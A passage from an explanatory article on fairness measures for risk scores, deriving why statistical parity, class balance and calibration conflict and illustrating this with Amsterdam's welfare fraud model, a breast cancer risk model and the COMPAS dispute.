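| Harsher on B's repayers | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 0.15 | 0 |

Raising the scores of six defaulters in B raises the average for B's defaulters to 0.55, the same as A's, but leaves the repayers' averages at 0.30 in A and 0.15 in B. Raising the scores of 24 repayers in B instead raises the average for B's repayers to 0.30, the same as A's, but leaves the defaulters' averages at 0.55 in A and 0.40 in B.

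The harsher version closes the negative-class gap by making 24 more repayers in group B look risky, while group A's repayers look exactly as risky as before. A gap of zero therefore does not show that the disadvantaged group has gained anything. Both changes also leave B's scores miscalibrated. At a score of 0.6, 18 of 26 people in B default in one version (69%) and 12 of 44 in the other (27%).

### Wrongful investigations in Amsterdam

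Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applicants with a risk score above 0.56 were investigated further.

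According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, one employee checked that a flagged case was worth investigating, another investigated it and a third made the decision, so a high score alone did not cause anyone to lose benefits. But investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes, and payments could be late in the meantime. The investigation itself harmed people whose applications were in order, so the concern is with the negative class.

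Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results of an eight-month analysis by investigative journalists. The positive class consists of the applications that caseworkers judged "investigation worthy". For the city's original model, the figures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality were as follows.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
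|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flagged ÷ whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ negative class | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False-positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The city chose to equalise the false-positive share, which is the proportion of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged. This is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the proportion wrongly flagged among only those whose applications did not warrant investigation. The city's choice made the disparity look smaller. The false-positive share was about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch applicants, while the false-positive rate was about 1.7 times as high.

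The difference comes from base rates, because

$$\text{false-positive share} = \text{false-positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate}).$$

Dividing each group's false-positive share by its false-positive rate shows that the negative class made up about 53% of the Dutch applicants in these data and 40% of the non-Dutch. Only people in the negative class can be wrongly flagged, so its smaller size among non-Dutch applicants kept their false-positive share down. If the city had brought both shares to 15%, the false-positive rates would have been about 28% for Dutch applicants and 37% for non-Dutch applicants. In an extreme case, a city could flag all ten people in the negative class in one group of 100 and only ten of the 90 in another group of 100, and both false-positive shares would be 10%.

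The city's measure suited the officials' aim of spreading the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups, because the false-positive share measures that burden per applicant. It also requires less information, since the city only has to find out which of the people it flagged were blameless. To calculate a false-positive rate, it would also need to know how many blameless people it left alone. When very few applicants belong to the positive class, the two measures are nearly equal. They differed here because around half of the applications in the data were "investigation worthy". But the city's target did not give blameless applicants from different groups the same chance of being left alone, which would require equal false-positive rates.

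Balance for the negative class compares the average scores of blameless applicants in each group. A blameless applicant with a score of 0.55 raises the group's average but does not add to its false-positive share or rate, because 0.55 is below the cut-off. The city cited data protection law and gave Lighthouse Reports only counts of right and wrong flags, so nobody outside the city can calculate the gap between the averages. The false-positive rates make it likely that blameless non-Dutch applicants also had the higher average.

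To reduce the disparity, the city reweighted its training cases. Among "investigation worthy" applicants, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other applicants. Non-Western applicants had been almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, but after the change the false-positive shares of the two groups were almost the same. However, the difference in false-positive rates between full-time parents and everyone else grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of such effects, for example that better results for migrants as a whole might leave migrant women no better off. Carey and Wu argue more generally that statistical measures protect only the "average" member of a group.

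The city tried the new model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications in 2023. (Lighthouse Reports gives the pilot's dates as June–August, the register as April–July.) The disparity returned in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more likely than men. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, without being clearly better at finding the right ones. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low, because more than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. That would explain the extra flags, but not why the disparity changed direction. The pilot suggests that equal error rates in one set of applicants are weak evidence that the rates will be equal in the next.

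The city stopped the pilot in November 2023 and went back to its caseworkers. According to the city's own analysis, the caseworkers were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Risk scores for advanced breast cancer

Clinical scores usually help decide who gets care, so a gap in scores between groups can hurt most the patients who have the disease. In *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model performance*, Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a model that estimates a woman's chance of advanced breast cancer over six years. Doctors can use it to decide whether she needs extra imaging, or a mammogram every year instead of every two. The data cover 931,186 American women aged 40 to 74 and about 3.3 million mammograms. The model's inputs are age, race and ethnicity, family history, past biopsies, body mass index and breast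 density.

The number of cancers the model predicted matched the number observed in every racial and ethnic group. This is nearly automatic when race is an input and researchers check the model on the data they built it from. But the scores of women who had the disease differed widely between groups. The study reports medians instead of averages, and these figures are for women with annual screening.

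| Group | Median score, advanced cancer | Median score, no advanced cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.577% | 0.438% |
| Hispanic | 0.322% | 0.210% |
| White | 0.298% | 0.220% |
| Asian | 0.194% | 0.171% |

Black women with advanced cancer had a median score three times that of Asian women with advanced cancer. The two groups' scores hardly overlap. Three-quarters of the Black women scored at least 0.384%, while three-quarters of the Asian women scored 0.250% or less. The typical Black woman *without* advanced cancer also scored more than twice as high as the typical Asian woman with it.

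At the 0.38% cut-off for "intermediate or high" risk, the model flagged 75.3% of the Black women with advanced cancer and 6.1% of the Asian women with it. This 69-percentage-point gap in true-positive rates violates equal opportunity. A doctor who offered extra screening only above that cut-off would offer it to few of the Asian women who turn out to have advanced cancer.

On a scale from 0 to 1, however, the difference between the two medians is only 0.0038. The difference between average scores gives equal weight to every cut-off from 0 to 1, and for a disease this rare, almost all of those cut-offs are far above anybody's score. An analyst who treated gaps below 0.01 as negligible would miss one of the largest disparities described here. For rare outcomes, it makes more sense to compare the averages as a ratio, or to compare true-positive rates at the cut-off that doctors use.

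Taking race out of the model narrowed the disparity. The medians for women with advanced cancer became 0.366% for Black women and 0.245% for Asian women, and the flagged shares became 47.5% and 16.7%. But the total number of cancers the model predicted was only 61% of the actual number for Black women, and 28% more than the actual number for Asian women. There were 192 advanced cancers among Black women with annual screening and 72 among Asian women. Applying the flagged shares to these numbers suggests that, among women with advanced cancer, the model without race flagged about 53 fewer Black women and 8 more Asian women. This estimate is rough because the study adjusted its percentages to the US population.

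Kerlikowske and colleagues conclude that race should stay in the model. They acknowledge the harm to Asian women with cancer and to Black women without it, who are more likely to have extra scans and the false alarms that follow. The model therefore has a positive-class gap that disadvantages Asian women and a negative-class gap that disadvantages Black women.

### Missed patients in two other models

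Adding race as an input had the opposite effect in a model that predicts whether a hospital will admit an emergency patient. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, the model without race correctly predicted 64.7% of white patients' admissions and 53.5% of Black patients' admissions. With race, the figures were 65.4% and 43.2%. The false-positive rate for Black patients also fell, from 11.5% to 7.1%.

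Both results probably arose because adding group membership moves people's scores towards their group's base rate. Advanced breast cancer was more common among Black women, so their scores rose. Judging by the accuracy figures in the admissions study, the hospital admitted about 28% of Black patients and 43% of white patients, so Black patients' scores fell. In each case the scores moved in the same direction in both classes, which helps one class and harms the other.

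True-positive rates can be similar even when base rates are very different. Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, tested models that detect a form of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart. They prioritized equal true-positive rates (equal opportunity) because American doctors miss the disease more often in Black patients. In their sample, 19% of Black patients had the disease, compared with 3% to 5% of patients in other groups. All three models in their fairness analysis met this criterion for Black patients, within a tolerance based on the four-fifths rule.

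Meeting it does not make a model good at finding the disease. One of the three missed 43% of all patients with the disease, and another missed 15%. It also matters which rates are compared. Hourmozdi and colleagues used the ratio of the groups' *false-negative* rates, the shares of patients with the disease whom a model misses. If a model finds 95% of the patients with the disease in one group and 90% in another, the ratio of true-positive rates is about 0.95, but the false-negative rate is twice as high in the second group. For a dangerous disease, the ratio of false-negative rates is probably the better warning.

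Checks like these have been rare in medicine. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* covers 45 prominent articles, found in a November 2023 search, on models for cardiovascular disease and COVID-19. None evaluated a fairness measure.

### Outcomes and class sizes

Both balance conditions depend on correctly recorded outcomes. Amsterdam admitted that its "investigation worthy" label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers applied it too readily to non-Dutch applicants, the positive class would include some people who had done nothing wrong, and flagging them would count as a success. In the amyloidosis study, the positive class contains only patients with a confirmed diagnosis, so it leaves out Black patients with undiagnosed disease, even though they were the reason for choosing equal opportunity. When the outcome is hospital admission, which a doctor decides,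 a patient who needed to be admitted but was sent home counts as a negative.

Even good records take time to collect, and testing six-year cancer predictions requires years of follow-up. To avoid waiting for ordinary casework, Amsterdam ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts reinvestigate the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. This is a good way to test a model before using it, but few institutions can repeat their investigations so easily.

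The positive class can also be very small. The Asian women with annual screening had 72 advanced cancers, so a flagged share of 6.1% is about four women. Two or three more flags would raise the percentage by half or more.

Neither condition also depends on how many people in each group belong to each class. Suppose that 80 of the 100 borrowers in group A defaulted instead of 40, and that the scores within each class kept the same distribution. A's defaulters would still average 0.55 and its repayers 0.30, so both balance gaps with group B would stay at 0.15. But the number of people in A above the cut-off of 0.5 would rise from 60 to 80, and A's overall average would rise from 0.40 to 0.50, which would widen the statistical parity gap from 0.20 to 0.30.

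## Why the three cannot all hold

When the number of defaulters in group A doubled and the scores within each class stayed the same, the statistical parity gap grew from 0.20 to 0.30, but both balance gaps stayed at 0.15. This change follows from an exact equation that relates the three gaps to the groups' base rates. The conflict between the three conditions also follows directly from that equation.

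### Splitting the overall gap

A group's average score is a mixture of its two class averages, with the base rate as the weight. Write a₁ and a₀ for the average scores of A's positive and negative classes, b₁ and b₀ for B's, and p_A and p_B for the base rates. Then

$$E[S \mid A] = p_A a_1 + (1 - p_A)\,a_0, \qquad E[S \mid B] = p_B b_1 + (1 - p_B)\,b_0.$$

Now imagine a group that has B's class averages but A's base rate. Its average score would be p_A b₁ + (1 − p_A) b₀, which for the 200 borrowers is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.25. The imaginary group differs from A only in its class averages, and from B only in its base rate. Subtracting its average from A's, subtracting B's average from it, and adding the two differences gives

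$$E[S \mid A] - E[S \mid B] = p_A(a_1 - b_1) + (1 - p_A)(a_0 - b_0) + (p_A - p_B)(b_1 - b_0).$$

In words, the overall gap is p_A times the positive-class gap, plus (1 − p_A) times the negative-class gap, plus the difference in base rates times the class difference in B. For the 200 borrowers, the overall gap is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.06 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.20. When A's base rate rises to 0.80, the first two terms still add up to 0.15, but the third becomes 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, so the overall gap is 0.30.

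The equation also applies to selection rates, since a yes-or-no decision is a score of 1 or 0. Amsterdam's first welfare model flagged non-Dutch applicants at a rate 18.5 percentage points higher than Dutch applicants. The published figures imply true-positive rates of about 59% for non-Dutch applicants and 44% for Dutch applicants. Of the 18.5 points, about 8.8 come from the gap in true-positive rates, 7.3 from the gap in false-positive rates and 2.4 from the difference in base rates.

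For COMPAS, we can roughly split the overall gap without knowing the base rates. Coston and colleagues found gaps of 0.156 and 0.174 within the two classes. The first two terms add up to a weighted average of these gaps, so their sum lies between those two values. The overall gap is 0.194, which leaves between 0.020 and 0.038 for the base-rate term, or about 10% to 20% of the total.

These splits are arithmetic and do not identify causes. Higher base rates can also widen the gaps within classes, because a model that associates a group's characteristics with default tends to raise the scores of that group's repayers too. The split depends slightly on the starting point. An equally correct equation weights the two class gaps by B's base rate and uses the class difference in A, which makes the base-rate term for Amsterdam 1.9 points instead of 2.4.

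### The impossibility

If all three gaps are zero, the equation reduces to

$$0 = (p_A - p_B)(b_1 - b_0).$$

A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. So either the two groups have the same base rate, or defaulters and repayers in B have the same average score. In the second case, the same is true in A, because A's class averages equal B's.

Equal base rates remove the conflict. If 40% of each group defaulted, the last term would be zero, and any score with both balance gaps at zero would also have statistical parity. A perfect predictor would then meet all three conditions.

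If base rates differ, a score can meet all three conditions only if people who default and people who repay have the same average score. This is true of any scores, including ones that are uncalibrated, inaccurate or assigned by a person, as long as each group has some people in each class.

The conflict also applies to human judges. Suppose a judge detains 70% of the defendants who would be arrested again and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. If 40% of group A and 20% of group B would be arrested again, the judge detains 40% of A (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) and 30% of B (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2). To detain equal shares of both groups while keeping the detention rate for each class the same across groups, the judge would have to detain defendants who would be arrested again and those who would not at the same rate.

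Kleinberg and colleagues say that the conflicts they discuss hold for "a system of human decision-makers" as much as for an algorithm. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) makes the same point about a related conflict. When an event is more common in one group than in another, no predictor can equalise more than one of three things across the groups: its error rates, the meaning of its predictions (how often the event follows a "yes" or a "no"), and the ratio of predicted to actual events. The exceptions are perfect predictors and those that always give the same answer.

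### Rescoring group B

Suppose the lender keeps group A's scores as they are and tries to remove the gaps by changing the two scores it uses in group B.

| Scores used | Gap over everyone | Gap among defaulters | Gap among repayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: 0.6 and 0.1 (original) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B raised by 0.15, to 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| B raised by 0.20, to 0.80 and 0.30 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
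| 0.4 for everyone in A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding 0.15 to every score in B raises its defaulters' average to 0.55 and its repayers' average to 0.30, the same as in A, so both balance conditions hold. A's overall average is still higher, 0.40 against 0.35, because more of its members default.

Adding another 0.05 to B's scores removes that gap but makes both of B's class averages 0.05 higher than A's. B's repayers now average 0.35 and A's 0.30, so B's repayers look riskier even though B has fewer defaulters. Giving all 200 people a score of 0.4 satisfies all three conditions, but it doesn't help the lender predict who will default.

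Raising B's scores does not change their order and may not change any decisions. At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender refuses the same 80 people under the first three versions, so its decisions violate equalized odds by the same amount in all three.

### Any two conditions

A score can meet any two of the conditions and still be informative. The equation then fixes the remaining gap:

- If both balance conditions hold, the overall gap is (p_A − p_B) × D, where D is the class difference, which is then the same in both groups.
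- If statistical parity and balance for the positive class hold, the negative-class gap is −(p_A − p_B) × D_B / (1 − p_A), where D_B is the class difference in B.
- If statistical parity and balance for the negative class hold, the positive-class gap is −(p_A − p_B) × D_B / p_A.

The 200 borrowers provide an example of each. The lender still cannot tell defaulters from repayers directly, so it can change only the two scores it gives in each group.

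| Conditions that hold | Scores in A | Scores in B | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both balance conditions | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.05 over everyone |
| Statistical parity, positive class | 0.6 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.325 | −0.0625 among repayers |
| Statistical parity, negative class | 0.3 and 0.05 | 0.6 and 0.1 | −0.125 among defaulters |

The minus signs follow from A's higher base rate. When the two groups have equal average scores in one class, their overall averages can match only if A's average in the other class is lower. In the second row, statistical parity requires B's repayers to have higher default scores, on average, than A's repayers. In the third, A's defaulters average 0.275 and B's average 0.40, so a lender who relies on the scores would tend to underestimate the risk of default among A's defaulters.

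The third row also required halving A's scores. If they had stayed at 0.6 and 0.1, B's higher score would have to be 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1. The halved scores still rank the people in A in the same order, but they are no longer calibrated, because 60% of the people in A with a score of 0.3 default.

Other fairness measures can also be combined only in small sets. *Maximal Fairness* (2023) considers seven measures for yes-or-no decisions about two groups, including equal selection rates and equal true-positive rates. It finds twelve combinations to which no further measure can be added, five with three measures and seven with two.

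### Yes-or-no decisions

Bargh and colleagues prove the impossibility for decisions. If the groups have the same true-positive rate, TPR, and the same false-positive rate, FPR, then the selection rate of a group with base rate p is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. Setting this equal for two groups with base rates p₀ and p₁ gives

$$(p_0 - p_1)(\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}) = 0.$$

If base rates differ, then, the true-positive rate has to equal the false-positive rate, and both equal the selection rate.

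Their example of a hypothetical mortgage lender shows all the possibilities. The positive outcome is repaying the loan, which a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young workers who apply would do. In each cell, the first figure is for experienced workers and the second is for young workers.

| Classifier | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Share preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
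| Equal error rates | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% | 43%, 34% |
| Unequal false-positive rates | 70%, 70% | 10%, 26% | 30%, 30% |
| Unequal true-positive rates | 45%, 80% | 30%, 30% | 35%, 35% |

Every informative classifier in the table fails one of the three tests. For example, the classifier with unequal false-positive rates gives repayers the same chance of being preselected in both groups. But to preselect 30% of the young applicants, it has to preselect 26% of the young non-repayers, compared with 10% of the experienced non-repayers.

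Bargh and colleagues also give a geometric version of the argument. Fix the share preselected at 30% and plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. For each group, the combinations that produce 30% lie on a straight line:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = 0.9 - 2\,\mathrm{FPR} \ \text{(experienced)}, \qquad \mathrm{TPR} = 3 - 9\,\mathrm{FPR} \ \text{(young)}.$$

The slope is 1 − 1/p, so two groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which cross only once. Here they cross where both rates are 30%. Choosing a different selection rate for both groups moves the crossing point along the diagonal where the two rates are equal.

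Bargh and colleagues call a classifier on this diagonal "random", though it does not have to involve chance. A bank that preselected everyone would be on the diagonal, and so would a bank that preselected people by the first letter of their surname, if surnames had nothing to do with repayment. In both cases, preselection is unrelated to whether a person will repay. When groups have different base rates, an institution can satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds only by using a classifier on this diagonal.

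The algebra was already known before 2026. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) states that equalized odds and statistical parity both hold only if the true- and false-positive rates are equal, and Bargh and colleagues credit Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, with an earlier analysis of the same pair. Bargh and colleagues add the diagrams and the application to Dutch rules on profiling. They also point out that base rates should be checked among the people a model will be used on, as well as in the data used to build it.

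### A missing exception

Kleinberg and colleagues mention the conflict between statistical parity and the two balance conditions in a short remark after the proof of their main theorem, which concerns calibration. They say that if each class has the same average score in both groups and the base rates differ, the groups' overall averages "cannot be the same". This is not quite right, because the overall averages are the same when the positive and negative classes have equal average scores, as they do if all 200 borrowers get a score of 0.4.

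The omission matters because the class difference compares only averages, so it can be zero even when the score is useful. Suppose that in both groups a score gives 0.5 to everyone who will repay, 0.1 to half of those who will default and 0.9 to the other half. Defaulters and repayers then both average 0.5 in each group, so all three gaps are zero whatever the base rates are. Yet anyone who knows the pattern can identify every defaulter from the score.

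This score meets the conditions only because low and high values cancel out, as they did for groups C and D. A lender with a cut-off of 0.7 would refuse 20 people in A and 10 in B, so the selection rates would differ.

This would not be a sensible risk score, since the risk falls from 100% at a score of 0.1 to zero at 0.5 and rises to 100% again at 0.9. But raw measurements can have this pattern. Very low and very high body temperatures are both signs of illness, for example, so sick and healthy patients could have similar average temperatures.

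### Scores that rise with risk

We can close this loophole with the mild assumption that people with higher scores are at least as likely to have the outcome as people with lower scores. For a group with base rate p, let r(s) be the share of members with score s who belong to the positive class. Then r(s) never falls as s rises.

The proof starts by rewriting the class difference D in terms of the covariance between score and outcome, a measure of how far the two move together. Since the average of S × Y is p times the positive class's average score,

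$$\mathrm{Cov}(S, Y) = p\,E[S \mid Y = 1] - p\,E[S] = p(1 - p)\,D.$$

So D is zero exactly when the covariance is zero. Only the risk at each score matters for the covariance, which means that Cov(S, Y) = Cov(S, r(S)). Now pick two members of the group at random, independently of each other, and call their scores S and S′. A standard identity for covariance gives

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S, r(S)) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\big[(S - S')(r(S) - r(S'))\big].$$

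If S is larger than S′, then r(S) is at least as large as r(S′), so the product inside the brackets is never negative. Its average is zero only if the product is always zero, in which case any two people with different scores have the same risk and the score is unrelated to the outcome. If risk rises anywhere within the range of the group's scores, D is above zero.

We can check this with group B. Two people picked at random from the group have different scores with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. When they do, their scores and their risks both differ by 0.5, so the product of the two differences is 0.25. Half of 0.32 × 0.25 is 0.04, and dividing by p(1 − p) = 0.16 gives a class difference of 0.25, as before.

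When base rates differ, therefore, any score that rises with risk in this sense in even one of the two groups fails at least one of the three conditions, unless it is uninformative in that group. Assuming that a score rises with risk is much weaker than assuming calibration, and any calibrated score meets the weaker assumption.

### Equal distributions

The strict versions of the three conditions, which compare whole distributions of scores, have no such loophole. To see why, apply the equation to the share of people who score above a cut-off t:

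$$\begin{aligned} P(S > t \mid A) - P(S > t \mid B) = {} & p_A\,\Delta\mathrm{TPR}(t) + (1 - p_A)\,\Delta\mathrm{FPR}(t) \\ & + (p_A - p_B)\,\big(\mathrm{TPR}_B(t) - \mathrm{FPR}_B(t)\big). \end{aligned}$$

Δ means A's rate minus B's at that cut-off. For the 200 borrowers and a cut-off of 0.5, the sum is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.40, which matches the difference between A's refusal rate of 60% and B's of 20%.

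If the two groups have the same score distribution overall and within each class, then the left side and both Δ terms are zero at every cut-off. With unequal base rates, the true-positive rate must then equal the false-positive rate at every cut-off, so defaulters and repayers have identical score distributions. The score is therefore independent of the outcome and doesn't help predict who will default.

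The odd score with values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 fails the strict conditions because its true-positive rate is 50 percentage points below its false-positive rate at cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.5, and 50 points above it at cut-offs between 0.5 and 0.9.

Barocas and colleagues prove the result slightly differently. They calculate the share of people with a particular score in one group and in the whole population. If the score satisfies the strict versions of all three conditions, these two shares are equal, and the group's share also equals the population's within each class. It follows that p(r₀ − r₁) = p_a(r₀ − r₁), where r₀ and r₁ are the shares of the negative and positive classes who have that score, and p and p_a are the proportions of the population and the group that are in the negative class. So either the group has the same base rate as the population or the score is equally common in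 both classes.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) gives the most general version. They represent each distribution of scores as a single vector, called a mean embedding, in a way that gives two distributions the same vector only if they are identical. The equation for averages then holds for the vectors as well, with the class difference replaced by the difference between the vectors for B's positive and negative classes, which they call the "predictive signal". When base rates differ and all the gaps between groups are zero, the predictive signal must be zero too.

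Their result also applies to the data that a model uses. Some researchers try to transform people's records into features that hide group membership, so that any model built on them will treat the groups equally. One method trains a second model to predict each person's group from the features, and adjusts the features until the second model fails. Matsui Smola and Smola show that when base rates differ, features that have the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each class, carry no information about the outcome. The reason is the same as for scores, with "has features of a certain kind" in place of "scores above t". They conclude that these methods all approximate "a goal that no method can reach", though features that allow small differences between groups can keep some of their predictive value.

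The result applies to one outcome at a time. Features that do not predict default might still predict another outcome, such as whether a borrower will move house. A developer who does not know which outcome the features will be used to predict cannot check the condition within each class, because the classes depend on the outcome.

### More than two outcomes

Barocas and colleagues note that the impossibility fails when the outcome can take more than two values. For example, suppose that in both groups a lender flags 10% of borrowers who repay on time, 30% of those who repay late and 50% of those who default.

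| Outcome | Borrowers in A | Flagged in A | Borrowers in B | Flagged in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 40 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Late | 20 | 6 | 60 | 18 |
| Default | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |

The lender flags 30% of each group and flags each class at the same rate in both groups, even though the groups have different outcomes and the flags are informative. This is possible because A has a larger share of borrowers at both extremes and B has a larger share in the middle. With only two classes, a group with a larger share of defaulters must have a smaller share of non-defaulters.

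The same decisions fail balance for the negative class if an auditor records only whether people defaulted. Non-defaulters then include both on-time and late repayers, and the lender has flagged 10 of 60 non-defaulters in A (17%) and 20 of 80 in B (25%). Whether the lender's decisions pass all three tests therefore depends on how finely the auditor records the outcome.

### Darlington's criteria

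The conflict was implicit in research on educational tests half a century ago. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American researchers asked whether tests used for hiring and college admissions were fair to Black applicants. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) trace this work in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* and find that it anticipated many ideas in machine learning.

In 1971 the psychologist Richard Darlington expressed four definitions of a fair test as conditions on three correlations: between group and score, between group and outcome, and between score and outcome. Write these as ρ_GS, ρ_GY and ρ_SY. His third and fourth criteria were

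$$\rho_{GS} = \rho_{GY} \times \rho_{SY} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \rho_{GS} = 0.$$

The criterion ρ_GS = ρ_GY × ρ_SY means that group and score are uncorrelated once we control for the outcome. The other criterion, ρ_GS = 0, requires no correlation between group and score, which is statistical parity for averages. If a test meets both, then ρ_GY × ρ_SY = 0, so either group or score is uncorrelated with the outcome. These are the same two exceptions as before, because with two groups and two outcomes, no correlation between group and outcome means equal base rates.

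For the 200 borrowers, the correlations are about 0.22 between group and default, 0.53 between score and default, and 0.41 between group and score. The correlation between group and score would have to be 0.12 to meet the product criterion and zero to meet statistical parity.

Darlington's product criterion is weaker than the two balance conditions together. With a yes-or-no outcome, it requires only that a weighted average of the positive-class and negative-class gaps be zero, so a gap in favour of group A in one class can offset a gap against it in the other. The criterion is meant to express that group has no direct effect on the score. Hutchinson and Mitchell think it does so only if group, score and outcome follow a joint normal distribution, which is impossible when any of them has only two values. The two formulas contradict each other algebraically, whether or not that assumption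 holds.

According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Darlington introduced the zero-correlation criterion, which he called "starkly simple", without dwelling on it. His proof of incompatibility concerned his first two criteria, which restated earlier definitions by Anne Cleary and Robert Thorndike. Cleary had called a test biased if it consistently over- or underpredicted a group's results. Thorndike wanted the ratio of people selected to people who would succeed to be the same in every group. Miconi used this ratio, of predicted to actual events, in 2017. Still, Darlington drew all four criteria on one graph, with the correlation between group and outcome fixed at 0.2. On such a graph, the line for the product criterion reaches zero only where the test has no correlation with the outcome.

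Cole reports in *Bias in Selection* that Darlington rejected all four definitions. He wanted institutions to decide openly how much extra weight to give to selecting members of a particular group. Cole instead proposed that applicants who could succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, a condition now called equal opportunity, and she linked it to Darlington's product criterion. Her condition concerns only the positive class, so on its own it is compatible with statistical parity. The conflict appears when equal treatment is also required for applicants who would fail. Petersen and Novick considered both conditions together in 1976.

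## What calibration adds to the conflict

When both balance conditions hold, the groups' average scores differ by (p_A − p_B) × D, where p_A and p_B are the groups' base rates and D is the average score of defaulters minus that of repayers. If the base rates differ, statistical parity requires D to be 0, so defaulters and repayers have the same average score. Calibration within groups instead requires the groups' average scores to differ by p_A − p_B, so D must be 1, which means every defaulter scores 1 and every repayer scores 0.

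The main theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues is that calibration conflicts with the two balance conditions. This result is separate from the conflict between statistical parity and the balance conditions, and much better known. Giving all 200 borrowers a score of 0.4 satisfies statistical parity and both balance conditions, but the scores are not calibrated. Perfect prediction satisfies calibration and both balance conditions, but it violates statistical parity.

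### Calibration and the average score

Calibrated scores in a group add up to the number of people who have the outcome. In group A, 60 people have a score of 0.6, and 36 of them default. The other 40 have a score of 0.1, and 4 of them default. The scores add up to 36 + 4 = 40, which is the number of defaulters, so the average score across the 100 people is 0.40, which is A's base rate.

Calibration alone therefore rules out statistical parity whenever base rates differ, without the exceptions that the other conflicts have. The gap between the groups' average scores is always p_A − p_B, or 0.20 for the 200 borrowers. To close it, a lender has to use scores that misstate the risk in at least one group.

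### The COMPAS dispute

The theorem became important because of an argument about COMPAS, which scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) examined scores from Broward County, Florida, which used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The analysis checked whether defendants were arrested again within two years, and counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk".

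| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher-risk score | 59% | 35% |
| Higher-risk score, among people with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low-risk score, among people with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among people with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |
| New arrest, among people with a low-risk score | 35% | 29% |

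ProPublica relied on the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. Among people with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have had a low-risk score.

Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that COMPAS is racially biased. The company relied on predictive parity, which requires that the same share of people above the cut-off in each group have the outcome. For COMPAS, the shares were 63% and 59%. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, relied on calibration. Because COMPAS scores are not probabilities, they checked whether people with the same score were equally likely to be arrested again whatever their race. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found that COMPAS roughly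 passed this test and also satisfied predictive parity at the cut-off ProPublica used and all higher ones.

The small differences that remained were in the opposite direction from ProPublica's complaint. A Black defendant with a higher-risk score was slightly more likely to have a new arrest than a white defendant with one. This can happen even if each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups, because a label that covers scores from 5 to 10 will correspond to a higher average risk in a group with more 9s and 10s.

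Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the range of cut-offs, so the disparity was not limited to ProPublica's main cut-off, which some critics considered too low. When ProPublica counted only high scores, Black defendants with no new arrest were three times as likely as their white counterparts to have a high score. Neither ProPublica nor its critics asked for statistical parity.

Both sides took their figures from the same records, and each was right about the condition it had chosen. It remained unclear whether a better tool could have satisfied everyone.

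### Two lines that cross once

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score cannot satisfy balance for both the positive and negative classes unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. From calibration, they use only the fact that each group's average score equals its base rate.

Let x be the average score of repayers and y the average score of defaulters. If both balance conditions hold, x and y are the same in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the overall average is (1 − p)x + py, and calibration makes it equal to p. So

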